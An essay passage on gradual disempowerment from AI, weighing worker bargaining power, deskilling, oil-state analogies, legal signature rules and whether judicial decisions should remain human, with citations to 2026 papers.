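Even a scarce skill may not give workers enough bargaining power. About 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them, although replacements would take years to train. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept a reduced number of flights going, and the government could tolerate the reduction for longer than the strikers could hold out. These workers were in effect an expert reserve, which protected the public from the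 interruption but also weakened the strikers. A national reserve of experts for AI failures could likewise weaken everyone outside it, if it lets a government manage without them.

Deskilling makes this worse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions treat human judgment as slow and delegate more to AI, people lose the ability to contest its decisions, and the change becomes irreversible. The last step is the most doubtful, since Britain's submarine builders recovered a skill they had largely lost, though they had a government that wanted them to recover it.

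Oil-rich states offer a partial test of the wider argument. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares an AI economy to countries such as Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, whose governments rely on oil money and need their citizens' labor less. It claims that most people there live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia. Saudi citizens still have little say over their government, so the comparison has some force. Norway, however, was already a democracy with strong institutions when it became rich from oil, and its citizens kept control. This suggests that explicit influence can survive when implicit influence weakens, if people secure it early enough.

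*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection. Accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI, but if AI stalls at some kinds of work, the people who do that work will keep their leverage.

Law can also give people leverage that the market would not. If a ruling is invalid without a judge's signature, the court still needs the judge even when an AI could write the ruling for a few cents. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) hypothesizes that work with a verified human presence will earn a narrow premium. A signature rule protects the public only if the judge can tell when to refuse to sign, and legislators can repeal the rule.

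### Should some decisions stay human anyway?

Some people would keep human judges even if AI decided better, partly because a judge can be held responsible. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), which is mainly about the military, argues that humans, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility. A defendant can demand an explanation from a judge, and a judge who abuses her power can lose her job. Green adds that people tend to find algorithmic decisions less fair, and cites the philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context.

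Wood and Rebera also argue that good judgment can't be written down as rules, because if it could, engineers would already have built it into machines. This argument is weaker than the one from responsibility, because language models learned most of what they do from examples, without anyone writing rules for it. The argument from responsibility would still hold if AI improved.

Requiring a human judge for the sake of legitimacy can put more innocent people in jail, though. If a judge wrongly jails 80 of every 1,000 defendants and an AI would wrongly jail 60, keeping the judge means wrongly jailing 20 more people, who may not feel that a human decision was worth it. The legitimacy argument also doesn't support having a judge who signs whatever the AI recommends. She can be blamed and punished for a ruling, but she can't explain or defend it, because she hasn't judged the case herself. Keeping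 a decision human for the sake of legitimacy therefore still requires a competent human.

People can keep authority over the values in a decision without making every prediction themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that someone has to choose how high a risk justifies jail, and that no data can settle this. A legislature could debate that threshold in public and let an AI estimate each defendant's risk. Anyone whose estimated risk exceeded the threshold could then have a hearing before a judge with the power to release them. To keep their judgment independent, judges would need to hear some cases from start to finish without seeing the AI's estimate.
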